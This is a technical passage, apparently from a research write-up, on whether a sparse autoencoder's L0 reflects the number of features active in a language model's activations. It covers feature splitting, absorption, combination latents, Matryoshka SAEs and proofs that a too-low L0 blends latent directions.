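Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with several coefficients at each dictionary size and plotted reconstruction quality against the resulting L0. These curves compare dictionaries at the same L0 or the same quality, not at the same coefficient. Training length also varied, from 4 billion tokens for the smallest dictionaries to 16 billion for those with a million latents. Neither the Claude nor the Gemma 2 results establish whether L0 rises or falls as dictionary size increases.

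### The same reconstruction error in a larger dictionary

A larger dictionary needs fewer active latents to reach the same reconstruction error. The GPT-4 formula predicts an error of 0.356 for an SAE with 1,048,576 latents at $k = 32$. An SAE with 131,072 latents would need a $k$ of about 88 to match it. Both SAEs would be reconstructing the same layer of the same model, so at most one of these values of $k$ can be the number of features active per token, and we can't tell from the error which one, if either, is right.

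The Gemma results in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* show the same pattern in measured errors rather than a fitted curve. A JumpReLU SAE with 65,536 latents had a squared error of 2.69 at an L0 of 19, while one with 4,096 latents needed an L0 of 38 to reach 2.62. The larger dictionary, with 16 times as many latents, had nearly the same error with half as many active.

This trade stops working when L0 is very high. At an L0 of around 640, the errors were 0.12 with 4,096 latents, 0.13 with 16,384 and 0.26 with 65,536. Much of the explanation is that the larger dictionaries had hardly any more latents in use. The shares of latents that were ever active on the evaluation text were 25.6 percent, 7.0 percent and 1.7 percent respectively, or about 1,100 latents in each dictionary. In the smallest dictionary, 626 of the roughly 1,050 live latents were active on an average token, so a typical live latent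 was active more than half the time.

Gao and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. From about $k = 256$, and especially at $k = 512$, their SAEs had many latents that were active very often, and enlarging the dictionary helped much less. When $k$ approaches the number of dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct well by learning the $k$ directions along which activations vary most, whether or not those directions correspond to features. They therefore apply their formula only to small $k$. An L0 in the hundreds may reflect this kind of solution rather than hundreds of separate features.

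### One latent for any activation

Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent. In two dimensions, for example, 360 latents pointing one degree apart would put at least one within half a degree of any activation. Scaling that latent to fit the activation would leave a squared error below 0.01 percent of the activation's squared length. Adding latents can make the error arbitrarily small, and the same construction works in any number of dimensions. L0 would be one however many features the activation contained, so good reconstruction at a low L0 doesn't show that few features are active.

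An SAE that uses only one latent per vector would need more than $10^{170}$ latents to leave at most 35 percent of the squared length of every possible 768-dimensional vector unexplained. Published SAEs have tens of millions of latents at most, so their success must depend on structure in the activations.

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with $k = 32$ on random 768-dimensional vectors. The error fell only as $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ on GPT-2 small. Doubling the dictionary thus removes about 3 percent of the error on random vectors and about 16 percent of the reducible error on real activations.

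However, the structure need not consist of one latent per feature. The same combinations of features recur in text, and an SAE can give a common combination its own latent. This milder form of the extreme case is the one that matters for published L0s. Splitting and absorption both involve latents that are more specific than the features they replace, and absorption tends to get worse as dictionaries grow.

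The GPT-4 formula fails in the extreme case because its second term predicts an error of at least 0.199 at $k = 32$, however large the dictionary is. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to have no such term, for the reason above, but it fit much worse without one. They suspect that part of each activation is close to unstructured noise, which an SAE can capture only by brute force. The error from that part does not appear to go away at any dictionary size people can train.

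### L0 values on Neuronpedia

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed the L0s of open-source SAEs in 2026. They included every SAE that was both on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and in SAELens, a software library for training and loading SAEs, if SAELens listed its L0. Most of the L0s were below 100, and such values were very common even for SAEs trained on large models. Based on their own sweeps over L0, they argue that most of the surveyed L0s are too low.

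Although many SAEs in the survey have an L0 below 100, this is weak evidence that language models usually have fewer than 100 features active per token. The reported values would be much the same if the models had 50 features active per token or 500, because researchers choose $k$, a target or a coefficient, and they have reason to prefer low values, which give shorter lists of latents that are easier to read. One group's choices can also account for many entries, since a suite like Gemma Scope includes several sparsity levels for each layer and dictionary size. The survey is good evidence of what researchers consider a usable L0.

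### Features that L0 leaves out

L0 doesn't count features whose vectors end up in the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, which can be large. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs may leave up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained, and the formula for GPT-4 gives 36 percent for a million latents at $k = 32$.

The size of the reconstruction error alone isn't enough to correct L0, because it doesn't determine how many features the error contains. Suppose an SAE explains 65 percent of an activation's squared length with 65 latents, each matching one feature and contributing 1 percent, and all the features are at right angles to each other. The other 35 percent could be 35 more features of the same size, for a true count of 100. It could also be 350 features that each contribute a tenth as much, for a count of 415. If it is all noise, the count is 65.

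Some of the error probably has causes other than missing features. The L1 penalty used in the Claude SAEs makes active latents too weak, which would leave an error even on a token where every feature had its own active latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also cite work by Engels and colleagues suggesting that part of the error may be non-linear, in which case that part would not be a sum of further feature directions.

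Larger dictionaries recover features that smaller ones miss. McDougall and colleagues treat this as known, but say it is still an open problem to measure how much an SAE misses and how much that matters in practice. When a larger SAE has a latent for a feature that a smaller one missed, the feature adds to L0 instead of to the reconstruction error, even though the language model is the same.

To test whether the missing part matters, researchers can replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and let the language model continue from there. When Gao and colleagues did this with their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The same SAE scores 98.2 percent on a more common measure, which compares using the reconstruction with setting the whole activation to zero. Zeroing the activation does so much damage that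 even a bad reconstruction scores well. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 19 scored about 94 percent on this measure, yet it raised the model's prediction loss by 0.378. At an L0 of 36, the increase was 0.241. The SAE with an L0 of 19 therefore left out information that the model uses, and some of that information was recovered when more latents could be active.

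## How splitting and absorption change the count

An SAE's L0 can differ from the number of active features even when its reconstruction is complete, as in the "Canada" example. The table lists the main patterns and how each changes the number of active latents on a token, compared with the latents it replaces.

| Pattern | Example | Active latents on the token |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting, new latents never active together | "starts with L" becomes one latent for capital L and one for small l | no change |
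| Splitting, new latents sometimes active together | two latents for two meanings of "how", both active when the meaning is unclear | more |
| Absorption | the "starts with S" latent is silent on "short" | fewer |
| Combination | one "red triangle" latent does the work of "red" and "triangle" | fewer |
| Duplication | two latents for the same feature | more |

### Feature splitting

A small SAE may have one latent that is active on every punctuation mark, while a larger SAE has separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes this in terms of sets. Let $A$ be the set of tokens on which the broad latent is active, and $A_1, \dots, A_r$ the sets for the specific latents. In a split, the specific sets together cover roughly $A$ and hardly overlap. Each latent adds to L0 the share of tokens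 on which it is active, so the split changes L0 by

$$\Delta L_0 = \sum_{j=1}^{r} P(A_j) - P(A).$$

This is zero if no two of the specific latents are ever active together. If they do overlap, L0 rises.

L0 can stay the same as an SAE grows and still undercount the active features. Suppose the language model represents a comma with two features, "punctuation" and "comma". A small SAE has a latent only for "punctuation", and a larger one has a single latent that blends both, so each SAE has one active latent for two active features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that the decoder direction of the larger SAE's comma latent then includes the punctuation direction. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the general category may also be the one that affects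 the model's behaviour.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting with sparse probing. They trained a classifier to predict a token's first letter from all the latents, with a penalty that favours using few of them. They then kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights and trained a second classifier on those alone. If going from $k$ to $k+1$ latents raised the classifier's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1) by more than 0.03, they counted the extra latent as part of a split.

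In one SAE on the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, the score for "L" rose by about 0.08 when the classifier used two latents instead of one. One latent was active on tokens starting with a lowercase l, and the other on tokens starting with a capital L. The score for "N" barely changed. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, splits were more common at lower L0.

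Splitting a "starts with L" latent into capital-L and small-l latents doesn't change L0, because a token can't start with both. But one may not be the right count. If the model has separate features for "starts with L" and "capital letter", the capital-L latent combines them and the count is one too low. The probing score also can't show whether latents are active together. An extra latent raises the score if it covers tokens that the others miss, so a letter that needs three latents may still have only one active on any token.

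In a LessWrong post on SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most latents were active independently, but a small fraction formed clusters whose members were active together more often than chance would predict. In one Gemma cluster, a latent for "some of" and a latent for "all of" were both active on "many of", and their relative strengths varied with how large a share the phrase implied. An SAE with its own latent for "many of" could represent the same phrase with one active latent instead of two.

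These clusters became smaller and rarer as dictionaries grew. Clarke and colleagues also counted each cluster once, however many of its latents were active, and on Gemma 2 2B this count was close to the ordinary L0. If overlapping latents greatly inflated L0, the cluster count should have been clearly lower than L0. However, the method drops weak links between latents, and it scores a pair by how often both are active relative to how often either is. A common latent and a rare one that is active only when the common one is get a low score, so the method would miss much of the overlap between general and specific latents.

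In the same post, Clarke and colleagues report that the mean number of latents active per token in GPT-2 small SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents rose with dictionary size and then levelled off at around 30. They ignored activations below 1.5, so the true L0s are higher. This rise could come from newly covered features or from overlapping splits. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that, when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts that the smaller SAE already had, but more sparsely.

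### Absorption in a model with four features

Absorption is a partial split in which a general latent remains but does not fire on some tokens where its feature is present, and a more specific latent supplies the missing vector. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it in synthetic data with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1 when present. The first feature was present in 25 percent of inputs and the other three in 5 percent each. They trained an L1 SAE with four latents, one for each feature.

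When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. Chanin and colleagues then changed only when the second feature could appear. It was still present in 5 percent of inputs, but only alongside the first. This made the first feature a parent and the second its child, as with "starts with S" and "short". The SAE still found the two unrelated features, but the parent latent was now active only when the parent was present without the child, and the child latent's decoder direction became the sum of both features' directions.

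The average number of features per input is the same as before, while the number of active latents is lower:

$$\text{features: } 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.40$$

$$\text{latents: } 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.35$$

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the reconstruction error does not show that L0 is 12.5 percent too low. The whole shortfall comes from the 5 percent of inputs that contain the child, where the SAE uses one latent for two features.

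### Why training favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. Write $v_p$ and $v_c$ for the directions of the parent and child, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). They considered SAEs with the following weights and no offsets:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $v_p - \delta v_c$ | $v_p$ |
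| Child latent | $v_c$ | $v_c + \delta v_p$ |

If only the parent is present, the parent latent has value 1, the child latent is zero, and the reconstruction is $v_p$. If both are present, the parent latent has value $1-\delta$ and the child latent has value 1, which gives

$$(1-\delta)\,v_p + (v_c + \delta v_p) = v_p + v_c .$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the L1 penalty changes. If both features are present with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent alone with probability $p_{10}$, the average sum of the latents' values is

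$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

With the numbers above, the sum falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so any positive penalty favours full absorption. L0, however, stays the same until $\delta$ reaches exactly 1, because the parent latent remains active at $1-\delta$. An SAE that is 90 percent of the way to full absorption therefore still has the correct L0.

The proof lets the child latent's decoder direction grow longer than one, but the sum of the latent values also falls if training fixes decoder directions at length one. In that case, the child latent's value rises to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. With both features present, the sum is then $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. A more serious limit is that the proof compares only SAEs of this form. It doesn't show that training reaches full absorption, and the evidence for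 that comes from the experiment.

When feature strengths vary, training often produces only partial absorption. Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength while keeping the child's at 1. When both features were present, the parent latent's activation was 0.22 at a parent strength of 1.00, 0.12 at 0.90, and zero at 0.75. These values are consistent with the child latent always supplying about 0.78 of the parent's direction and the parent latent supplying the rest. L0 is therefore two when the parent is strong and one when it is weak, although both features are present each time. In another variant, the parent was absent in 5 percent of the child's appearances. When both features were present, both latents were active, so the count was right, although the parent latent's activation was too weak. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a LessWrong post about the same kind of data,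 adds that absorption under imperfect co-occurrence depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but absorption can still help them represent more features with a fixed number of active latents. Chanin and colleagues tested this with twelve features. The parent was present with probability 0.4, the child in 60 percent of those cases, and each of the other ten with probability 0.15. An SAE with one latent per feature would need an average of 2.14 active latents. Full absorption reduces this to 1.90, which fits within the limit of $k = 2$ in their BatchTopK SAE. The SAE learned a clear absorption pattern. L0 is 2 with or without absorption, but absorption changes how many features the active latents represent.

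Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different kind of merging, in which a shared latent such as "fruit" replaces the latents for apple, banana and pear. Here the SAE does lose information. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, they derive that one shared latent is cheaper than $k$ separate ones when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1},$$

where $k$ is the number of related features present and $\alpha$ is the size of the part that is specific to each. The boundary is where the cost of $k$ latents, $k\lambda$, equals the cost of one latent plus an error of $k\alpha^2$. With three features and $\alpha = 0.5$, it lies at 0.375. The formula predicted the switch to within 15 percent in all 30 synthetic settings that they tested. This kind of merging can reduce a count of three to one, but a weak enough penalty prevents it. In the proof by Chanin and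 colleagues, no positive penalty is weak enough.

### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and colleagues first noticed absorption in a real model in this example. In a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. However, it does not activate on the token "short", although the language model can spell the word and a linear probe on the raw activation classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activates instead.

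Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short", latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 usually does.

To check that the model uses this part, Chanin and colleagues gave it a prompt with the first letters of a few words, followed by a request for the first letter of "short". They set each active latent to zero in turn and recorded how far the score for S fell relative to the average score of the other letters. They added back the SAE's reconstruction error so that inserting the SAE did not change the model's output. Zeroing latent 1085 had an effect above 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and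 repeated the test, its effect disappeared.

This is good evidence that two features share one latent on this token. The model represents and uses the fact that the word starts with S, but no separate latent is active for it. Latent 1085 probably carries other properties of the word too, so it probably stands for more than two features.

### How often it happens

The absorption rate extends this test to all 26 letters. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues first used sparse probing to find the main latent, or several if the letter had split. They collected the tokens on which all these latents were inactive but the linear probe was correct. On each of these tokens, or on a random 200 if there were more than 200, they estimated the effect of removing each active latent. They recorded an absorption if the largest effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0 and the latent with the largest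 effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of open-source ones. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the absorption rate rose with dictionary size and fell with L0. Both trends make sense, because a larger dictionary has room for more latents as specific as "short", and a lower L0 increases the benefit of using one fewer active latent. The rate showed no obvious pattern across layers, but it varied widely between letters. Absorption also appeared in the group's own L1 SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in their TopK SAEs on the Llama model.

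In an example from Bussmann and colleagues, a larger dictionary represented more features without using more latents on the token "Lily". In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". An SAE with 1,000 latents had a similar latent and a separate one for "Lily". In the larger SAE, the latent for female words was not active on "Lily", so only one of the two was active on that token.

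The published absorption rates are probably too low, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. Their rule misses cases where two latents jointly absorb a feature, and it excludes partial absorption, where the main latent is still weakly active. Excluding partial absorption matters less for L0, because a weakly active latent still counts towards it. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has by then moved the spelling information to the position where it outputs its answer, so removing latents at the original word has little effect.

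### Combination and duplicate latents

An SAE can merge features even when they don't form a hierarchy. *Broken Latents*, another LessWrong post, describes an L1 SAE with eight latents trained on four features, each present independently with probability 0.2. Ideally four latents would match the features and the other four would die. Of the four extra latents, only two died. One was a duplicate, and one represented two of the features together. When both of those features were present, only the combination latent was active.

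The true L0 in this data is 0.8. The two combined features occur together in 4 percent of inputs, so the combination latent lowers L0 to 0.76. If the duplicate latent copies one of the other two features and both copies are active whenever that feature is present, L0 rises by 0.2 to 0.96. L0 is then 0.16 too high, compared with 0.04 too low with only the combination latent, yet both dictionaries could reconstruct the inputs as well as the correct one.

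Whether a latent is a combination depends on what the features are, which is hard to settle. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, argued from synthetic data that SAEs learn combinations instead of the underlying features. A commenter showed that the directions they had called features in their first dataset were not the ones an L1 penalty should recover. One of them agreed in the comments that the SAE there "isn't really learning 'composed features.'" Researchers can misidentify the features even in data they made themselves, so they will struggle to tell whether "red triangle" is one feature or two in a language model.

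### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

*Broken Latents* also describes an early remedy, the tied SAE, which forces each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be identical. Absorption requires them to differ, as the table of weights above shows. Tying them solved the problem on the toy data, even with eight latents for four features. Tying failed when the SAE had fewer latents than features and some features occurred together, and tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still had similar problems.

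Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced, change the loss instead. They order the latents and require the first few to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. For Gemma 2 2B, the groups contained the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536 latents. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

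$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where the last term is the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. Suppose that "female" is among the first 2,048 latents and "Lily" comes later. If "female" went silent on "Lily", the full dictionary could still reconstruct the token, but the smallest group would have nothing to represent the female part with. Its error would rise, so silence now has a cost.

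Bussmann and colleagues trained these SAEs on layer 12 and compared them with BatchTopK SAEs of the same size. At an L0 of 40 for both, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first-letter task | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Two SAEs trained on the same layer and with the same L0 can differ tenfold in how often a first-letter feature lacks its own latent.

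Matryoshka SAEs had slightly worse reconstruction, and training them with five groups took about 50 percent longer. Giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss recovered some of the model's predictive performance but brought back more absorption. On models that play chess and Othello, where board positions supply a list of known features, Matryoshka SAEs were no better than other designs and did slightly worse at high L0. The smallest group is also in effect a very narrow SAE, and *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow SAEs blend correlated features into single latents, so Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but introduce this blending.

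In synthetic data with a hierarchy of 20 features, a Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly, while a standard SAE absorbed the parent features. However, Bussmann and colleagues adjusted the Matryoshka SAE's penalty during training to reach the true L0 of 1.2338. The result shows that the design can find the right latents when its L0 is tuned to the true value, but not that it can find that value itself.

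*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE in another way. Earlier methods looked for pairs of latents in which the specific one is active only when the general one is. Tree SAE adds a second condition on how the two latents combine in the reconstruction. Cao and colleagues report that it learns many more parent-child pairs than existing SAEs and performs about as well as they do on several standard benchmarks.

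### Estimating the error on a real token

The shortfall that absorption causes is simple to write down. If feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens, and another latent absorbs it on a share $r_i$ of those, the average number of features without their own active latent is

$$\sum_i p_i r_i .$$

In the four-feature model only the parent contributes, and $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$ is the shortfall found earlier.

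First-letter features are the only family for which $r_i$ has been estimated on a large scale. Every token in the task has exactly one first letter, so the BatchTopK rate of 0.49 means about half a feature per token goes uncounted. For an L0 of 40, that is an error of just over 1 percent. This figure is approximate because the rate comes from a list of single words, while running text uses some words far more often than others.

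The total could be much larger, since a token has many general properties besides its first letter. If 20 of them were present and other latents absorbed each at the same rate, 40 active latents would stand for about 50 features. Both the 20 and the assumption of equal rates are guesses. First letters may be unusually easy to absorb, because a word like "short" always starts with the same letter and a latent for the word can always include it. No single word determines whether a sentence is sarcastic, so a latent for a word can't absorb sarcasm in the same way. Measuring $r_i$ for sarcasm, or for any other property on the list, would require labelled examples and a task on which the model visibly uses the feature.

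Another approach is to break latents into parts with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. In one example, a meta-SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs that used an average of four parts per latent. These explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions of their largest BatchTopK SAE, compared with 42 percent for a Matryoshka SAE, so the BatchTopK latents share more structure with each other. These results don't justify multiplying an L0 of 40 by four to estimate 160 features per token, because the researchers chose both numbers and several latents active on the same token may contain the same part.

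The available evidence suggests that L0 is more likely to undercount than overcount the features that active latents represent in wide, very sparse SAEs. Absorption is common in these SAEs, and the clusters of overlapping latents that would raise the count become rarer as dictionaries grow. No one has measured enough kinds of features to say whether the shortfall on an ordinary token is closer to one feature or to several dozen.

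## Proofs of what a wrong L0 does

Absorption already lets an SAE represent more features than it has active latents. In an appendix to *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that if an SAE can't use enough latents on some inputs, the reconstruction error alone pushes its decoder directions away from the true features. This result is more general than absorption because it needs no sparsity penalty and no hierarchy among the features. A low L0 would then leave some features out of the count and also keep the remaining latents from matching single features.

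The proofs cover only an L0 that is too low. For an L0 that is too high, the relevant mathematics is older and comes from signal processing.

### Two features and one active latent

Theorem F.1 covers the smallest possible case, in which two features have orthogonal unit directions $v_1$ and $v_2$. The SAE has two latents, but only the one with the higher score can be active on an input. Each latent uses the same direction $d_i$ for encoding and decoding, and the SAE has no biases, so an active latent reconstructs the input $x$ as $(d_i \cdot x)\, d_i$.

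Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fix the second latent at $v_2$ and let the first one vary:

$$d_1 = \frac{\alpha v_1 + (1-\alpha) v_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}} .$$

The correct dictionary has $\alpha = 1$. In the example, each of the two features has strength 1 when present. The first feature is present alone in 40 percent of inputs, both are present in another 40 percent, and the rest contain neither. The true L0 is therefore $0.4 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1.2$.

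The table gives the squared error for three dictionaries, with every direction scaled to length one.

| Latent directions | Error, first feature alone | Error, both features | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| $0.6\,v_1 + 0.4\,v_2$ and $v_2$ | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| $v_1$ and $v_1 + v_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The separated dictionary fails when both features are present because it can represent only one of them. The blended dictionary is slightly wrong on every non-empty input, but its expected error is less than half that of the separated dictionary.

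The proof fixes the second latent at $v_2$, so it does not cover the pair $v_1$ and $v_1 + v_2$. In the example, $v_2$ is never active alongside the blend, because the blend scores 1.39 and $v_2$ scores 1 when both features are present. If the latents are instead $v_1$ and one pointing along $v_1 + v_2$, the second scores 1.41 against 1 for $v_1$ when both features are present, and 0.71 against 1 when only the first is present. The right latent is then active in each case, and the reconstruction is perfect.

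The best dictionary therefore averages 0.8 active latents per input, while the data averages 1.2 active features. Its L0 is a third too low even though its reconstruction error is zero. This is absorption again, since the second feature never appears without the first. Tying the encoder to the decoder prevented absorption in some earlier toy data, but it doesn't help here because the limit of one active latent keeps $v_1$ inactive. The zero error depends on the features' fixed strengths. If the ratio between them varied from input to input, no single direction would fit every input that contains both.

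The 0.154 blend is close to the best the first latent can do if the second is fixed at $v_2$ (the minimum is 0.153, at $\alpha \approx 0.62$). This is effectively the problem of an SAE with one latent. *Feature Hedging*, by Chanin and colleagues, calculated the loss for that case with the second feature accompanying the first either a quarter or three quarters of the time. Both times, the minimum lay between $v_1$ and $v_1 + v_2$, and adding an L1 penalty did not move it.

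Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generalize the example by comparing $\alpha = 1$ with an equal blend. If $P_1$ is the probability of the first feature alone and $P_{12}$ the probability of both, the errors are $P_{12}$ and $P_1/2$ respectively, so the equal blend has the lower error when $P_{12} > P_1/2$. A smaller blend reduces the error whenever $P_{12}$ is above zero, even for features that rarely occur together, though sometimes by very little. With $P_1 = 0.4$ and $P_{12} = 0.01$, the best first latent contains about 0.025 of $v_2$ for each unit of $v_1$, and the error falls from 0.0100 to 0.00975.

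### The slope at the correct dictionary

Theorem F.2 allows any number of features, all at right angles, with one latent for each and a TopK rule with any $k$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start from the correct dictionary and tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$:

$$d_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{v_i + \varepsilon v_j}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}} .$$

The inputs that matter are those on which latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ did not make the top $k$. Call this event $A$. On such an input, the correct dictionary misses the vector $s_j v_j$ entirely, which leaves an error of $s_j^2$. The tilted latent supplies a little of the missing vector, about $\varepsilon s_i v_j$, and the error becomes

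$$\frac{(s_j - \varepsilon s_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2} \approx s_j^2 - 2\varepsilon\, s_i s_j .$$

The tilt does harm on other inputs. If latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is absent, the reconstruction now contains an unwanted bit of $v_j$, which costs about $\varepsilon^2 s_i^2$. If both latents are active, the cost is about $\varepsilon^2 (s_i^2 + s_j^2)$. However, these costs grow with the square of $\varepsilon$, while the gain on $A$ grows with $\varepsilon$ itself. With strengths of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the gain on an input in $A$ is about 0.02, and the cost on any other input is at most 0.0002. At $\varepsilon = 0$ only the gain contributes to the slope of the expected error:

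$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}\left[s_i s_j \mid A\right].$$

Both strengths are positive on $A$, so the slope is negative if $A$ can happen. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and an SAE that starts there will move away from it during training.

The token from earlier has features of strength 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so an SAE with $k = 2$ leaves out the last two. Tilting the strongest latent towards the 0.5 feature reduces this token's error at a rate of $2 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 2$ per unit of $\varepsilon$, and tilting the next latent reduces it at a rate of 1. With $k = 3$, the SAE leaves out only the 0.1 feature, and tilting the three active latents towards it reduces the error at rates of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Every active latent is pulled towards every feature that the SAE leaves out, but only weakly when those features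 are weak.

A slope gives the direction of the drift but not its size. When all strengths are about 1 and the two features rarely occur together, the gain and the costs balance when $\varepsilon$ is roughly the share of latent $i$'s active inputs that fall in $A$. If that share is 1 percent, this tilt alone still leaves the latent's cosine similarity to the correct direction above 0.999. Such a latent would be wrong by the theorem's standard, although no one inspecting it would notice.

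### How large k must be

Event $A$ requires only that some inputs have more than $k$ active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the theorem as a result about $k$ below the true L0, but its condition doesn't involve the true L0, which is an average. Suppose there are only two features, each active alone in 10 percent of inputs and both active together in another 5 percent. The true L0 is 0.3, yet the theorem applies to an SAE with $k = 1$ because some inputs have two active features.

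A TopK SAE whose $k$ equals the true L0 is therefore still under pressure if the number of active features varies. For the earlier set of five features, each present with probability 0.4, a correct dictionary would leave out the following if the features occurred independently:

| $k$ | Inputs with more than $k$ active features | Share of active features left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 54% |
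| 2 | 32% | 21% |
| 3 | 9% | 5% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

The pressure fades as $k$ rises, with no special change at the true L0 of two, and disappears only at $k = 5$, the maximum. With $k = 5$, the correct dictionary would still have a measured L0 of two, or more if superposition caused interference.

This problem affects BatchTopK much less. A batch of 500 such inputs contains about 1,000 active features, usually give or take a few dozen. With $k = 2$, the SAE can keep 1,000 latents active across the batch, so on average it leaves out only the weakest 1 percent or so of the active features. This is probably why the BatchTopK SAEs in the paper's toy experiments could learn the correct features at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK SAEs but expect their results to carry over because the two designs are so similar. However, the calculation suggests that TopK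 would leave out about twenty times as many features at the same $k$, which is an important difference. The number of active features surely varies between tokens of real text, so even a TopK SAE set to the true average would probably learn somewhat blended latents.

### The sign of the blend

The theorem implies that the blend should always be positive, because including some of $v_j$ in latent $i$ helps whenever $A$ can happen. But in the same paper's toy experiments, when L0 was slightly too low, only positively correlated features blended positively. Uncorrelated features did not blend, and negatively correlated features blended with a minus sign.

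The expectation $\mathbb{E}[s_i s_j \mid A]$ is positive whatever the correlation, because both strengths are positive on every input in $A$. A negative correlation makes $A$ rarer, which weakens the pull but doesn't reverse it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are therefore wrong to suggest, in a remark after the proof, that correlation determines the expectation's sign.

A more likely explanation is the decoder offset $b_{\text{dec}}$, which the SAEs in the experiments have but the theorem leaves out. The theorem's SAE is the special case of an SAE with offsets where all the offsets are zero, so it is still not at a minimum. But training can reduce the error by changing the offset instead of tilting the latents.

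In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features of strength 1, present with probabilities 0.25 and 0.2. The latent learned the first feature cleanly. The decoder offset learned the direction of the second feature, with a length of 0.2, the feature's average strength over all inputs.

With that offset, the reconstruction has 0.8 too little of the second feature on the fifth of inputs that contain it and 0.2 too much on the rest. These errors average to zero, both over all inputs and over those where the first feature is present, so tilting the latent towards the second feature would do as much harm as good. Without the offset, the reconstruction would have 1 too little of the second feature on inputs that contain it and no error on the rest, so a positive tilt would help.

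The same reasoning works for any pair. Let $a_i$ be the value of latent $i$ and $r_j$ the amount of feature $j$ missing from the reconstruction, which is negative if there is too much. The slope at the correct directions becomes $-2\,\mathbb{E}[a_i r_j]$. The best offset makes $r_j$ average to zero, so

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,\operatorname{Cov}(a_i, r_j).$$

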